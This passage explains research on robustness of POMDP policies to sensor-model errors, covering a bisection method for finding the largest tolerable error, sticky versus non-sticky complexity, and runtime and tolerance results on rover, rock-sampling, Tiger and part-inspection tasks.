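But as with the false cliff edge, the false state with the lowest V(ŝ) isn't necessarily the one that causes the most harm. The formula also ignores later attacks. In simulation, collisions stayed near zero with up to 35% of observations corrupted, which is good evidence about the attacks tested but doesn't guarantee the same result under others.

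### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

A designer may not know how large a sensor error to plan for. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with the loss the designer can accept and find the largest sensor error the policy can tolerate without exceeding that loss.

Their setting is a partially observable MDP with a known table of observation probabilities. An error of δ means that each probability may be wrong by up to δ. If a sensor detects a fault 90% of the time, for example, δ = 0.05 allows anything from 85% to 95%. The method halves the range of possible δ repeatedly:

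1. Try the midpoint of the range.
2. Find the policy's lowest value over all sensor models within that δ.
3. If the loss is acceptable, search the upper half of the range next. Otherwise, search the lower half.

Bisection works because a larger δ only adds models, so the worst case can never improve. It takes 24 halvings of the range 0 to 1 to find δ to within a ten-millionth.

The computation time depends on whether the uncertainty in step 2 is linked. The policy here is a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between memory nodes as observations arrive. In the "sticky" version of the problem, the sensor's error depends only on the true state and the action, so it must be the same at every memory node. This links the worst cases across nodes, and no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. In the "non-sticky" version, the error may also depend on the history. Kraske and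 colleagues prove that it is enough to let the error vary by memory node, which makes the uncertainty rectangular and the problem solvable in polynomial time.

The non-sticky answer is always safe for the sticky problem, though it may be stricter than necessary. For a simplified planetary rover that checks the size and texture of sand before crossing it, accepting a 10% loss allows an error of up to 0.101 in the non-sticky version and 0.108 in the sticky one.

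The running times differ far more. In the grid tasks below, a robot looks for valuable rocks with a noisy sensor. In the Tiger tasks, an agent listens for a tiger before choosing which door to open.

| Task | States | Non-sticky | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 1.7 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | 31 minutes | Not reported |
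| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 0.006 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.013 seconds | Out of memory |

The comparison is rough because the sticky method's times omit some overhead and the grid tests used different horizons. Although Tiger has few states, the sticky method performs poorly on it because more of the unknown sensor probabilities affect the result.

Tolerance also varies greatly between tasks. In a version of Tiger with no time limit, an error of 0.003 can reduce the policy's value by 5%. On the 5 × 5 grid, the same percentage reduction takes an error of 0.14.

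The analysis can also help in choosing between policies. Kraske and colleagues compared two rules for inspecting parts, one built for a machine that is 99% accurate and one for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each rule let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts when used with the machine it was built for. The rule for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error over most of the range.

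These guarantees require a complete and correct model of everything except the sensor, and a policy with finite memory. They also assume that observations impossible in the original model stay impossible, so they do not cover an attacker who shows the agent something new. Under these assumptions, the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal. For each of three tasks, Kraske and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 extreme sensor models, and the worst caused almost exactly the loss that the method had calculated.
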